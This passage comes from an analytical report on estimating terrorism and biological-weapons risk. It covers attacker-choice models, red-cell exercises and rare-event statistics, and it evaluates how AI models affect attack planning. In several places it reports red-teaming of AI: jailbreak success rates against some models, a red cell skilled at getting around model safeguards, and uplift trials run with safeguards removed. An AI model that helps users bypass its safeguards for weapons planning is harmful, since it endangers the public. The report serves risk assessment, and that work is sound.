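| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y works about twice as often as X for both kinds of attacker, but X has the better overall record only because the elite attackers mostly use it. A defender who has only the bottom row will therefore strengthen the defences against X. If the new defences push everyone towards Y, each group will succeed about twice as often as before.

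### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) proposed three ways to represent the attacker's decisions. The simplest turns the event tree into a decision tree. Wherever the terrorists have a choice, the analyst replaces the experts' probabilities with a rule that the terrorists take the option with the greatest expected damage. In the two-route example, they would always use route A until the defender blocked it and then always use route B. This rule accounts for the switch, but not for the group sometimes using route B before route A was blocked.

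The second approach has three steps. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees it and chooses the most damaging attack still available, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. A vaccine, for example, can help after an attack only if the defender bought it beforehand. The analyst looks for the investments that make the worst outcome as mild as possible.

The third approach uses game theory, which studies decisions by people whose best choice depends on what others do. It can show when a defender should be unpredictable. Suppose the defender in the two-route example has one patrol, which can block one route a day. If the patrol always guards route A, the attacker uses route B and succeeds 8 percent of the time. If the patrol picks a route at random each day, with a 5/9 chance of A and a 4/9 chance of B, the attacker's chance of success is about 4.4 percent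 on either route (0.10 × 4/9 for A, 0.08 × 5/9 for B). Knowing these odds doesn't help the attacker unless they also know where the patrol is that day. Los Angeles International Airport has used such models to plan dog patrols and vehicle checkpoints.

In all three approaches, the analyst may misjudge the attacker's options, goals or beliefs. The 4.4 percent figure is correct only if there are exactly two routes and the attacker cares only about success. A real group might find a third route, prefer a famous target or stick to a weapon it knows. DHS noted that a terrorist acts on the damage he expects to cause, which may be very different from the damage a government model predicts. Analysts would therefore need to know terrorists' beliefs to use a decision model properly, when they already struggle to learn about their actions.

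The National Research Council argued that if a defender prepares for an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, an attacker with a different goal will cause no more deaths than predicted. This holds if the analyst has included every attack that matters and estimated the damage correctly. Even then, a defender who spends the whole budget on the deadliest attack may neglect an ordinary bombing that a group is planning.

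Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of possibilities for what the attacker knows, then choosing the defence whose worst expected result across that range is least bad. In the two-route example, blocking route A reduces the risk by 17 to 83 percent, depending on how many attempts switch to route B. If a 17 percent reduction is enough to justify the block, the defender can go ahead without predicting how many will switch.

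These methods require defining risk as statistical decision theory does, as the average loss that follows from a particular action. Against an attacker who adapts fully, blocking route A leaves an expected 0.08 successes a year, and the random patrol leaves 0.044. Each figure is the risk of a defensive action, not of route A itself. A list of dangerous places or weapons can suggest where to look for improvements, but the defender still has to compare the likely results of each possible action.

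### When misuse moves to another AI model

The same applies to a safeguard on an AI model, such as a filter that refuses dangerous requests. The imaginary chatbot raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task from 10 percent, with a search engine, to 12 percent. Suppose 100 people a year attempt the task with harmful intent, and the developer blocks all of them from using the chatbot. If they all go back to the search engine, ten would still succeed, so the safeguard prevents two successes a year rather than twelve.

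Suppose 11 of 100 people would succeed with an open-weight model. If everyone switches to it, the safeguard prevents only one success. If 20 people give up and 80 switch, there are 8.8 successes, and the safeguard prevents 3.2. The safeguard's value depends on the next best tool and on how many people are willing to use it. Running an open-weight model may take extra equipment and skill, so a safeguard can discourage some people even when a good substitute exists.

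A safeguard's value also changes over time. It is most useful when a model can do something dangerous that no freely available tool can do. Once open-weight models catch up, the safeguard prevents less harm, though the delay may have given defenders time to fix vulnerable software or prepare medical supplies.

Safeguards at different companies can achieve more together than separately, like the blocks on routes A and B. If two companies offer equally capable models, each can truthfully argue that its own filter achieves little as long as the other has no filter. This is a reason for companies to agree on common standards, or for governments to require them. But such standards do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

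Evidence that attackers use substitutes is easier to find than evidence that safeguards cause them to switch. In October 2025 OpenAI described malicious users who appeared to use several AI models, including other companies' models. The following month, Google's threat analysts reported that Russian state hackers had attacked Ukraine with malware that queried an open-weight model. Some substitutes are also easier to misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common jailbreaking method. The most secure DeepSeek model tested answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

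None of this shows how many people changed tools because a safeguard stopped them. The hackers may have chosen an open-weight model because it was cheap or easy to build into their software. A company that blocks an account usually can't tell whether the user gave up or went elsewhere, so a fall in misuse on its own service may overstate the benefit. Companies could learn more by comparing records of banned accounts, and by checking whether misuse of other models rises after one company strengthens a safeguard.

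## Red-cell analysis

An analyst can predict that attackers will switch to another route only if somebody has thought of that route. Governments set up red cells to find such routes by planning attacks on paper from the adversary's point of view.

### The CIA's Red Cell and its namesakes

Two days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, CIA Director George Tenet created a group called the Red Cell. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* attributes the surprise of the attacks partly to a failure of imagination, which Tenet did not want repeated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he asked the group to "tell me things that others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. A former member interviewed in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* recalled that Tenet wanted the building's loose cannons and wild thinkers in one room. The group worked only on terrorism for about a year, until Tenet extended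 its remit to everything the agency covered.

The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the most important failure had been one of imagination. It recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The commission thought that if CIA analysts had planned an attack with a hijacked airliner from the enemy's point of view, they would soon have found that the hard part was recruiting a suicide attacker able to fly a large jet. Intelligence officers could then have looked out for extremists taking flying lessons. But the commission already knew which plot to pick. A red cell in 2000 would have produced many other plots too, each with its own warning signs to watch for.

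Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) is a good guide to this kind of work, but the term "red team" covers several different jobs. In a conversation published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko described a team of six or seven security experts that the US Federal Aviation Administration formed in 1995. The team consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners, and the agency did little about it. This was penetration testing, in which testers try to get through real defences. Unlike a penetration test, which can prove that a weakness exists, a red cell can't prove that its plot would work, but it can consider attacks that nobody could safely rehearse.

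A devil's advocate argues against whatever colleagues have concluded, whether or not any enemy thinks that way. The Alexander Hamilton Society makes a similar distinction between a red team and a "B team", a second group that produces a competing analysis from the policymaker's perspective. Red-teaming an AI model is different again, because the testers can succeed without a plan, a target or a motive.

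### How an exercise works

Suppose the managers of the water plant want to know how somebody might shut it down. They first give the red cell an identity, such as a former contractor with a grudge who wants to close the plant for a week and stay out of prison. They then give it $5,000, six weeks, one accomplice and whatever a contractor would remember about the site. The players may use only information that such a person could get, and they may not question the plant's staff.

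The team then writes a plan, noting what each step assumes. Outside judges score it. A water engineer might rate whether the plan is technically sound, and a police officer whether anyone would notice the preparations. The team shouldn't score its own plan. Zenko told WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015) that the theme of the book was "you can't grade your own homework." Finally, the organisers ask the team which steps it found difficult and which ideas it dropped.

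A red-cell exercise may show managers that an attack plan depends on an entry pass nobody cancelled when a contractor left, but not how likely the attack is, because they began by assuming an attacker with a grudge, money and time. If three of ten teams write plots that use an old pass, the 30 percent describes the teams' ideas, not how often real attackers would use one. The players are also poor stand-ins for some attackers, because they are usually well-educated, salaried people who may overlook what an angry or careless person would do.

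### Why a convincing plot is unlikely to happen

A plot becomes more convincing as its authors fill in the details, but each new detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. The conjunction rule in probability states that two things cannot happen together more often than either happens at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even specialists break this rule. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but the average estimate for it was about three times as high. The invasion gave a reason for the break,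 which made the longer story easier to believe.

Red cells invite this error because they write stories in which every step leads to the next. Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In experiments that the psychologist John Carroll published in 1978, people who had pictured a particular candidate winning the American presidential election then rated that candidate's chances higher.

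Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful check on a plan's overall odds. If a plan has seven steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan succeeds about 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Most people would expect better odds from seven steps that will each probably work. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the estimate for each step. At 90 percent a step, the plan succeeds 48 percent of the time, and at 70 percent, only 8 percent.

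The calculation can also mislead by understating the risk. An attacker who fails at a step may be able to try again. Two independent tries at each step raise the chance of passing a step from 80 to 96 percent and the chance of completing the plan from 21 to 75 percent. The 21 percent also applies to only one plan, once somebody has decided to attempt it, and many unlikely plots can add up to a serious risk, as the paths of an event tree can.

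### Tests of structured analytic techniques

Red-cell analysis is one of the structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to stop analysts from settling too early on one answer. American intelligence agencies adopted these techniques widely after September 11 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2016 Artner, Girven and Bruce of RAND found that the agencies did not systematically check whether the techniques worked. Their pilot review of intelligence publications found that those using the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. The techniques may have helped, but the analysts who chose to use them may have been more open-minded to begin with, and the review did not establish that their conclusions were more often right.

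Experiments on accuracy have been less favourable. Most concern the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists every explanation, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave fifty intelligence analysts a problem with known correct probabilities and randomly assigned some of them to use this method. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent.

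Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also compared analysts trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. The researchers cut the average error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts.

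None of these experiments tested a red cell, so they are only indirect evidence about one. They do suggest that a procedure can widen or organise an analyst's thinking without making the final probability estimate more accurate. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) also warn that many of the techniques push against one error and may cause the opposite one. A red cell counters complacency, so an agency that already sees plots everywhere would probably do better with a team asked to explain why most of them never happen.

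### RAND's experiment with language models

In the summer of 2023, researchers at RAND used red cells to test whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes twelve cells of three people. Each was supposed to include a strategist, somebody with experience in biology and somebody who knew language models. The organisers wrote four scenarios with different attackers, from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled A, and one had the internet and a model labelled B. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. They could not use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English.

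Four judges with expertise in biology and four with expertise in security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). For each plan, the judge who gave the lowest score spoke first, then the one who gave the highest, and after a discussion everyone scored it again. The researchers multiplied the biological and operational ratings and took the square root. A plan rated 9 on one and 1 on the other therefore scored 3, while an ordinary average would have given it 5.

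| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the cells without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

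Each score in the table comes from a single team of three, so the comparison is weak. The researchers estimate that a study of this size could detect a difference of about one point, but their figures imply that it would miss a real effect of that size roughly half the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, moving it from "untenable" to "problematic" on the judges' scale. The result makes it unlikely that these models transformed the plans, but it does not rule out that they helped.

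One odd team could also shift the average. The internet-only cell in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise, and it scored lowest of the four internet-only cells. If it had matched the average of the other three, the gap between cells with and without a model would have nearly doubled.

Three extra cells showed how much scores depended on the players. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model's help. The third consisted of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. The organisers added it after noticing that other cells were struggling, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. Mouton and colleagues attribute this mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. The judges also scored this cell's plan without the discussion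 that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put its score below the best of the original twelve.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND had overstated its conclusion when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, since the study covered only planning. He also objected that RAND did not name the models, so readers could not tell which kinds of model the result applied to, and that a single score does not show why a plan failed. He added that the same difference might have been statistically significant with more participants, but in RAND's case that would have shown that the models made the plans worse. The better argument is that a larger study might have found a different average.

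Another limitation is that the experiment tested the models with their safeguards in place, as an ordinary customer would use them. Model A refused so many questions that its users often went back to a search engine. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attackers who can remove the safeguards or use a model that has none.

### Later exercises with stronger models

In May 2025 Anthropic published a similar comparison using models with their safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 percent, those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Every plan still contained at least one critical failure.

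Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score up to 2.8 times the internet-only group's would keep the risk acceptable, and that a fivefold increase, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which the company considered too close to the lower limit to be reassuring. The upper limit could not have been reached in this trial, because the internet-only group scored 25 percent and either version of the limit would have required a score above 100 percent.

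Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats these results as an update to RAND's, because models had improved substantially in the meantime. Better models probably explain part of the difference, since the stronger model also helped more within Anthropic's own trial. But Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, shortened the time and changed the scoring, so the two studies don't show how much they explain.

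By April 2026 the focus had shifted from novices to people with scientific training. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Claude Mythos Preview would help somebody develop a catastrophic weapon. The median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate exercise, ten biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons background had up to 16 hours to write a plan with the model. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which would make a bad plot longer and more persuasive.

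The results soon became harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic said its judgement about Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." For the next version, Mythos 5.1, the company concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this conclusion depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human testers. The assessment therefore still depends heavily on a few people's scores, as it did in 2023.

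Weak plans may also be less reassuring than they look. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning skill that is learned by practice and hard to write down. Written plans cannot settle that dispute, so researchers have also run laboratory trials.

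### Turning plots into threat models

A red cell is most useful at the start of an assessment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls extensive open-ended red-teaming crucial for finding risks that the existing literature has missed. An analyst can then turn a red cell's plot into a threat model by writing down who attacks, with what, by which steps and to what effect. Each part needs its own evidence. Records of past attacks may show how many people try, an experiment can measure whether AI helps with a difficult step, and a penetration test can check whether a defence works.

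*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a planning exercise for only part of its risk calculation. One of the report's danger signs is an AI system that helps people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's would rate satisfactory. Righetti separately estimates how many people have the necessary laboratory skills, how many of them would attempt an attack and how many the authorities would stop.

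Red cells can also show evaluators which ability to test first. Suppose a plot has six steps that each have an 80 percent chance of success and one that has a 5 percent chance, so the whole plot has about a 1.3 percent chance. An AI model that raised the hard step to 50 percent would raise the plot's chance to about 13 percent, while one that made the other six steps certain would raise it only to 5 percent.

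## Estimating attacks that have rarely or never happened

A red cell can describe an attack that has never happened, but it can't estimate how often to expect one. To estimate frequency, statisticians usually start by counting past events, and for the gravest attacks the count is often zero. Suppose nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in the past 50 years. Dividing zero by 50 gives a rate of zero, which would mean the attack is impossible. Three standard methods avoid that conclusion and give 6, 2 and 1 percent a year.

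### Fifty years without an attack

All three methods assume that the danger is the same every year and that one attack doesn't affect the next. If attacks happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

P(no attacks) = e^(−λT)

If no attack has occurred in T years, the rule of three gives 3/T as an upper bound on the annual rate, or 6 percent a year for 50 years. At that rate, the chance of going the whole period without an attack is e^(−3), or about 1 in 20. The 6 percent is an upper bound, not a best guess. If the true rate is higher, the world was very lucky to go so long without an attack.

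Laplace's rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the best guess for the chance of an event next year after s events in n years. Here that is 1/52, or about 2 percent. The rule follows from assuming that every probability between 0 and 100 percent was equally likely before anyone looked at the record. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a report by a group of scientists who advise the US government, uses the rule to show that someone who has seen only white swans should still leave some chance that the next one will be black. JASON adds that the rule is for people with no other information. Anyone who had considered how much Australian wildlife differs from Europe's would have hesitated to predict the colour of Australian swans from European ones.

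The third estimate uses a Jeffreys prior, which initially weights each possible rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ and so favors low rates. Its technical advantage is that the answer is the same whether the analyst works with the rate or with the average wait between attacks. After no events in T years, the average estimate is 0.5/T, or 1 percent a year. In effect, the prior adds half an imaginary attack to the record, compared with a whole one under Laplace.

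The record can't show which is right. The chance of 50 years without an attack is 61 percent if the true annual rate is 1 percent and 37 percent if it is 2 percent, so the evidence for the lower rate is less than twice as strong. A rate of 0.1 percent fits the record better than either. The methods differ in the assumptions made before seeing the data, and the same 50 years without an attack can't be used to test those assumptions.

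Waiting for more data takes too long. If the true risk is 0.6 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack in n years is 1 − 0.994ⁿ, which is 26 percent after 50 years and reaches 95 percent only after about 500. The weapons, the attackers and the police would all change in that time, so the assumption of a constant rate would fail long before the data became useful.

Even over shorter periods, a lull in attacks can indicate either lower or higher risk, depending on the place. Claude Berrebi and Darius Lakdawalla studied terrorist attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004. They found that a long time without an attack indicated lower risk for most towns, but higher risk for important places such as regional and national capitals.

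The count also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which the analyst takes the rate. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 forecasters. They disagreed over whether to count only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons or to include suspected and attempted ones. Most chose the narrow definition and got a base rate of zero for most of the questions. Those who looked at epidemics that killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years had past cases to count, but their rates still ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, depending on the period and the epidemics they included.

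### Estimating large attacks from smaller ones

Seismologists can estimate how often great earthquakes occur from the many small ones, because each step up the magnitude scale makes an earthquake about ten times rarer. Terrorist attacks show a similar pattern. The number of attacks that kill at least x people is roughly proportional to x^(−1.4), a relationship known as a power law. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are therefore about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. If death tolls followed a bell curve, as people's heights do, the number of attacks would fall much faster at high death tolls.

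Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this pattern to test whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The database lists the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, separately from the others that day. After they removed it, the largest remaining attack was a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

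They then fitted a curve to the attacks that killed at least ten people, about 8 percent of the total. To see how much the result depended on a few large attacks, they refitted the curve to 10,000 random samples of the record, each the same size as the original and drawn with repeats allowed. Across these fits, the average chance that a deadly attack would kill at least 2,749 people was about 0.000027. Multiplying this by 13,274 attacks gives 0.36 expected attacks of that size, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30 percent.

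A power law is only one curve that fits. Clauset and Woodard tried two others, which decline faster among very large attacks, and a statistical test could not tell the three apart. They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021 with three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks a year. These are their estimates of the chance of at least one attack as large as the one on New York:

| Shape of the curve | 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
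|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The three curves nearly coincide over the range where most of the attacks lie but separate beyond it, where the forecast matters. Other reasonable choices widen the range of estimates further. When Clauset and Woodard used an algorithm to set where the tail begins, instead of fixing it at ten deaths, the power-law estimate rose to 35 percent, with an interval from 18 to 67 percent. When they fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon, it rose to 56 percent. All the estimates support their main conclusion, that an attack of this size was not an outlier, but they are much less useful for determining whether the chance is 10 percent or 50 percent.

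The forecasts depend even more on the number of attacks. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The method treats every attack as another draw from the same worldwide distribution, so a roadside bomb in Iraq raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe as much as a plot against New York does. JASON had made a simpler calculation from an earlier version of the data. Assuming about 240 attacks a year, it put the chance of another attack on that scale in the following decade at about 7 percent. With 2,000 attacks a year, the same calculation gives 43 percent, close to Clauset and Woodard's 46 percent.

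Some evidence supports treating small and large attacks as products of the same process. Clauset and Kristian Gleditsch studied nearly 400 terrorist groups and found that larger, more experienced groups attacked more often, but each attack was no deadlier. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), Clauset and Woodard call the regularity of the worldwide pattern a puzzle, since each attack depends so heavily on chance local circumstances. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) questions how useful any prediction of rare events can be if it rests on past events alone.

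The method is weakest for kinds of attack that are absent from the data. JASON gives the example of a terrorist nuclear bomb, which might be very rare and still be more likely than the curve implies, because the curve is based on attacks with guns and explosives. An analyst also can't learn much from a thousand bombings about how many people an engineered virus might kill, because an epidemic can keep growing after the attack.

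### Attacks that come in clusters

So far, each attack has been independent of the others. In practice, one attack often follows soon after another, because a group has begun a campaign, somebody wants revenge or somebody copies what they saw on the news. A self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process after the statistician Alan Hawkes, allows for this by raising the expected rate after every attack and then letting it fall back:

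rate now = μ + the sum, over all past attacks, of a × e^(−b × time since that attack)

Here μ is the background rate, a is the amount the rate jumps after each attack, and b is the speed at which that increase fades. On average, each attack directly sets off a/b others. With a background rate of two attacks a year and a/b = 0.5, the long-run average is 2/(1 − 0.5), or four attacks a year. Earlier attacks set off half of these.

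Clustering makes a record of attacks less informative. With these numbers, the variance of the count over a long period is four times what it would be for independent attacks, so 100 attacks give about as much information about the average rate as 25 independent ones. A record with no attacks gives information only about the background rate, not about how many attacks might follow the first.

Gentry White, Michael Porter and Lorraine Mazerolle compared terrorism in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand using a self-exciting model, in which each attack raises the chance of more. A good fit doesn't prove that attackers imitate one another, because a war or a single busy group can produce the same bursts of attacks. The evidence on copycats is mixed even for American mass killings, which researchers have studied closely. Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015) estimated that each mass killing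 with firearms led to at least 0.3 more, and that the risk stayed elevated for 13 days on average. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) examined mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no convincing sign of contagion within a similar number of days. Estimates from shootings may not apply to biological weapons, since a copycat can't prepare one in two weeks.

### The record of unconventional terrorism

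The most useful public record of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism is a database at the University of Maryland. It covers ideologically motivated groups and individuals, and includes plots and attempts to obtain materials as well as attacks. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 77 percent of the events involved chemicals and 22 percent biological agents, with some overlap.

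About one in five biological events (28 of roughly 132) reached the stage of an attack or attempted attack, compared with about half of the chemical events. Just over half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and can't spread from person to person. Since 2011 every biological attack or attempted attack in the database has used a toxin. CBRN effects are known to have killed 546 people across all the attacks, but Binder thinks the true figure is probably higher because the number of deaths is unknown for 28 of the attacks.

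The attacks came in bursts, mostly from a handful of organisations: the cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, and it reported only two other events in the whole period. The average of about eight attacks a year is therefore a poor guide to any particular year. A forecaster would do better to ask how often a determined group like Aum appears, which happened only a few times in 34 years.

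At least 43 percent of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency. Binder argues that researchers should not have grouped insurgents with terrorists, because insurgents often have more resources and a safer place to work. If so, an analyst estimating the danger from a lone actor in a peaceful country should exclude most of these attacks. But that leaves fewer attacks from which to estimate a rate. There were no attacks with a living biological agent in the twelve and a half years from 2012 to mid-2024. By the rule of three, that alone rules out only rates above 24 percent a year.

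JASON ran into a similar problem with Aum's attempt to spread anthrax near Tokyo in 1993. It attributed the failure to the cult's mistaken use of a harmless vaccine strain. A count of deaths would leave out the attack, and a count of attempts would treat it like any other. Neither would show how close the cult came to succeeding, which matters most to a forecaster.

### Cases that never reach the record

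Maryland's researchers use only public sources, so they miss plots that police or intelligence services have kept quiet. Some cases also surface years later. Binder's *Pick Your POICN* describes an earlier version of the database, which had 517 events up to 2017. The current version has 76 more, and no year after 2017 had more than ten, so at least six of the additions must date from 2017 or before.

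Databases of ideological attacks deliberately exclude other cases, such as poisonings with a purely personal motive, even if the poison is the same. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* (Binder, 2025) introduces a separate database for such crimes. This gap matters because, according to Binder, sophisticated work with biological agents has been extremely rare and confined to criminals with inside access. Databases can also include events that never happened. START, the Maryland centre, found that most older datasets had treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check whether an event had happened at all.

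Ricin, a poison from castor beans, shows how much under-reporting could distort estimates. Suppose public reports show about 0.3 ricin incidents a year in the United States, while experts who know of unpublished investigations believe there are more than ten. If the experts are right, an analyst who relied on public reports would underestimate the number of incidents more than thirtyfold.

A successful mass poisoning would be hard to hide, so the missing cases are presumably almost all failures, hoaxes and early arrests. Adding them raises the number of attempts but lowers the success rate per attempt, so the expected number of successes stays about the same. The risk of a deadly attack would therefore not be thirty times higher. The missing failures become important if something makes success easier.

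This is a good reason to record failures carefully. Binder thinks abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. JASON proposed collecting records of hoaxes, expressions of interest, attempts to obtain restricted materials and failed attacks to find out whether they predict more serious events. It warned that some of these signals would be false, because groups may exaggerate or hide their abilities.

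### The Lugar survey

When there are few past attacks to estimate from, governments often ask experts instead. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists, and 85 replied. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), the median estimates of the chance of an attack somewhere in the world within five years were 10 percent for a nuclear attack, 10 percent for a major biological attack by terrorists, 15 percent for a chemical attack and 25 percent for a radiological "dirty bomb". Lugar put the combined risk at "as high as 50%" over five years and as high as 70 percent over ten.

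Lugar noted that one couldn't simply multiply the figures, because the four risks were not independent. Yet multiplying the medians as if they were independent gives almost the same results:

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) ≈ 48 percent

The same calculation for ten years gives 67 percent. If the four risks depended on the same few terrorist groups, the combined figure could be much lower. In the extreme case, where the other three attacks happened only alongside a dirty bomb, it would be 25 percent.

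Others soon repeated the numbers with less care. The appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects nearly two decades of citations. One headline presented the 70 percent as the chance of a nuclear terrorist act, and an academic paper presented the worldwide estimates as risks to the United States. Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal was more sceptical, suggesting in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable.

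Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the attacks had happened by 2024. That conclusion depends partly on how the question was worded. Lugar asked about a "major" chemical attack with "numerous fatalities" but didn't say how many, and al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of attacks in 2007, within the five years he asked about. A stricter question would have specified the number of deaths required and their cause.

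Even if everyone agrees that nothing happened, one outcome is weak evidence about the forecast. Suppose one expert had put the chance of an attack within five years at 50 percent and another had put it at 10 percent, and a reader trusted them equally. Five years without an attack were 1.8 times as likely under the second expert's forecast (0.9/0.5), so the reader's confidence in that expert should rise from 50 to 64 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take five independent forecasts of this kind, all followed by no attack.

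Other forecasts from the same years don't provide five independent tests. Lugar's ten-year estimates came from the same people as his five-year estimates and covered the same first five years. Physics Today's *Preventing an attack* (2009) reports that the congressional commission predicted an attack by the end of 2013 unless governments took urgent action, so a defender of the forecast can always reply that they did. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) lists Lugar's survey among several predictions of a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years that followed the activities of Aum Shinrikyo. If the forecasters were all reacting to the same event and reading one another's work, their failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be.

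The survey's respondents also seem to have been too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. The median respondent expected two new nuclear-armed countries within five years and four within ten, but only North Korea tested its first bomb in that time. One respondent had already described the results as pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). The survey probably overstated the danger, but the absence of an attack is not enough to show by how much.

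### What AI changes

JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model for predicting a kind of attack that has never occurred, and advised the Pentagon to work on smaller questions that researchers could test. AI strengthens the case for this advice. Past attacks show how often people succeeded when they had to find the materials, learn the techniques and avoid the police without AI, but they don't show how that rate would change if AI removed one of these obstacles.

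Two imaginary worlds with the same history show why. In both, successful attacks happen at a rate of 0.6 percent a year, so both have about a 74 percent chance of 50 years without one. In the first world few people try, and in the second many people try but nearly all of them fail. An AI model then raises the chance of success to 10 percent in both:

| | Few attempts | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
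| Attempts a year | 0.1 | 6 |
| Chance of success before AI | 6% | 0.1% |
| Successes a year before AI | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Successes a year with AI | 0.01 | 0.6 |

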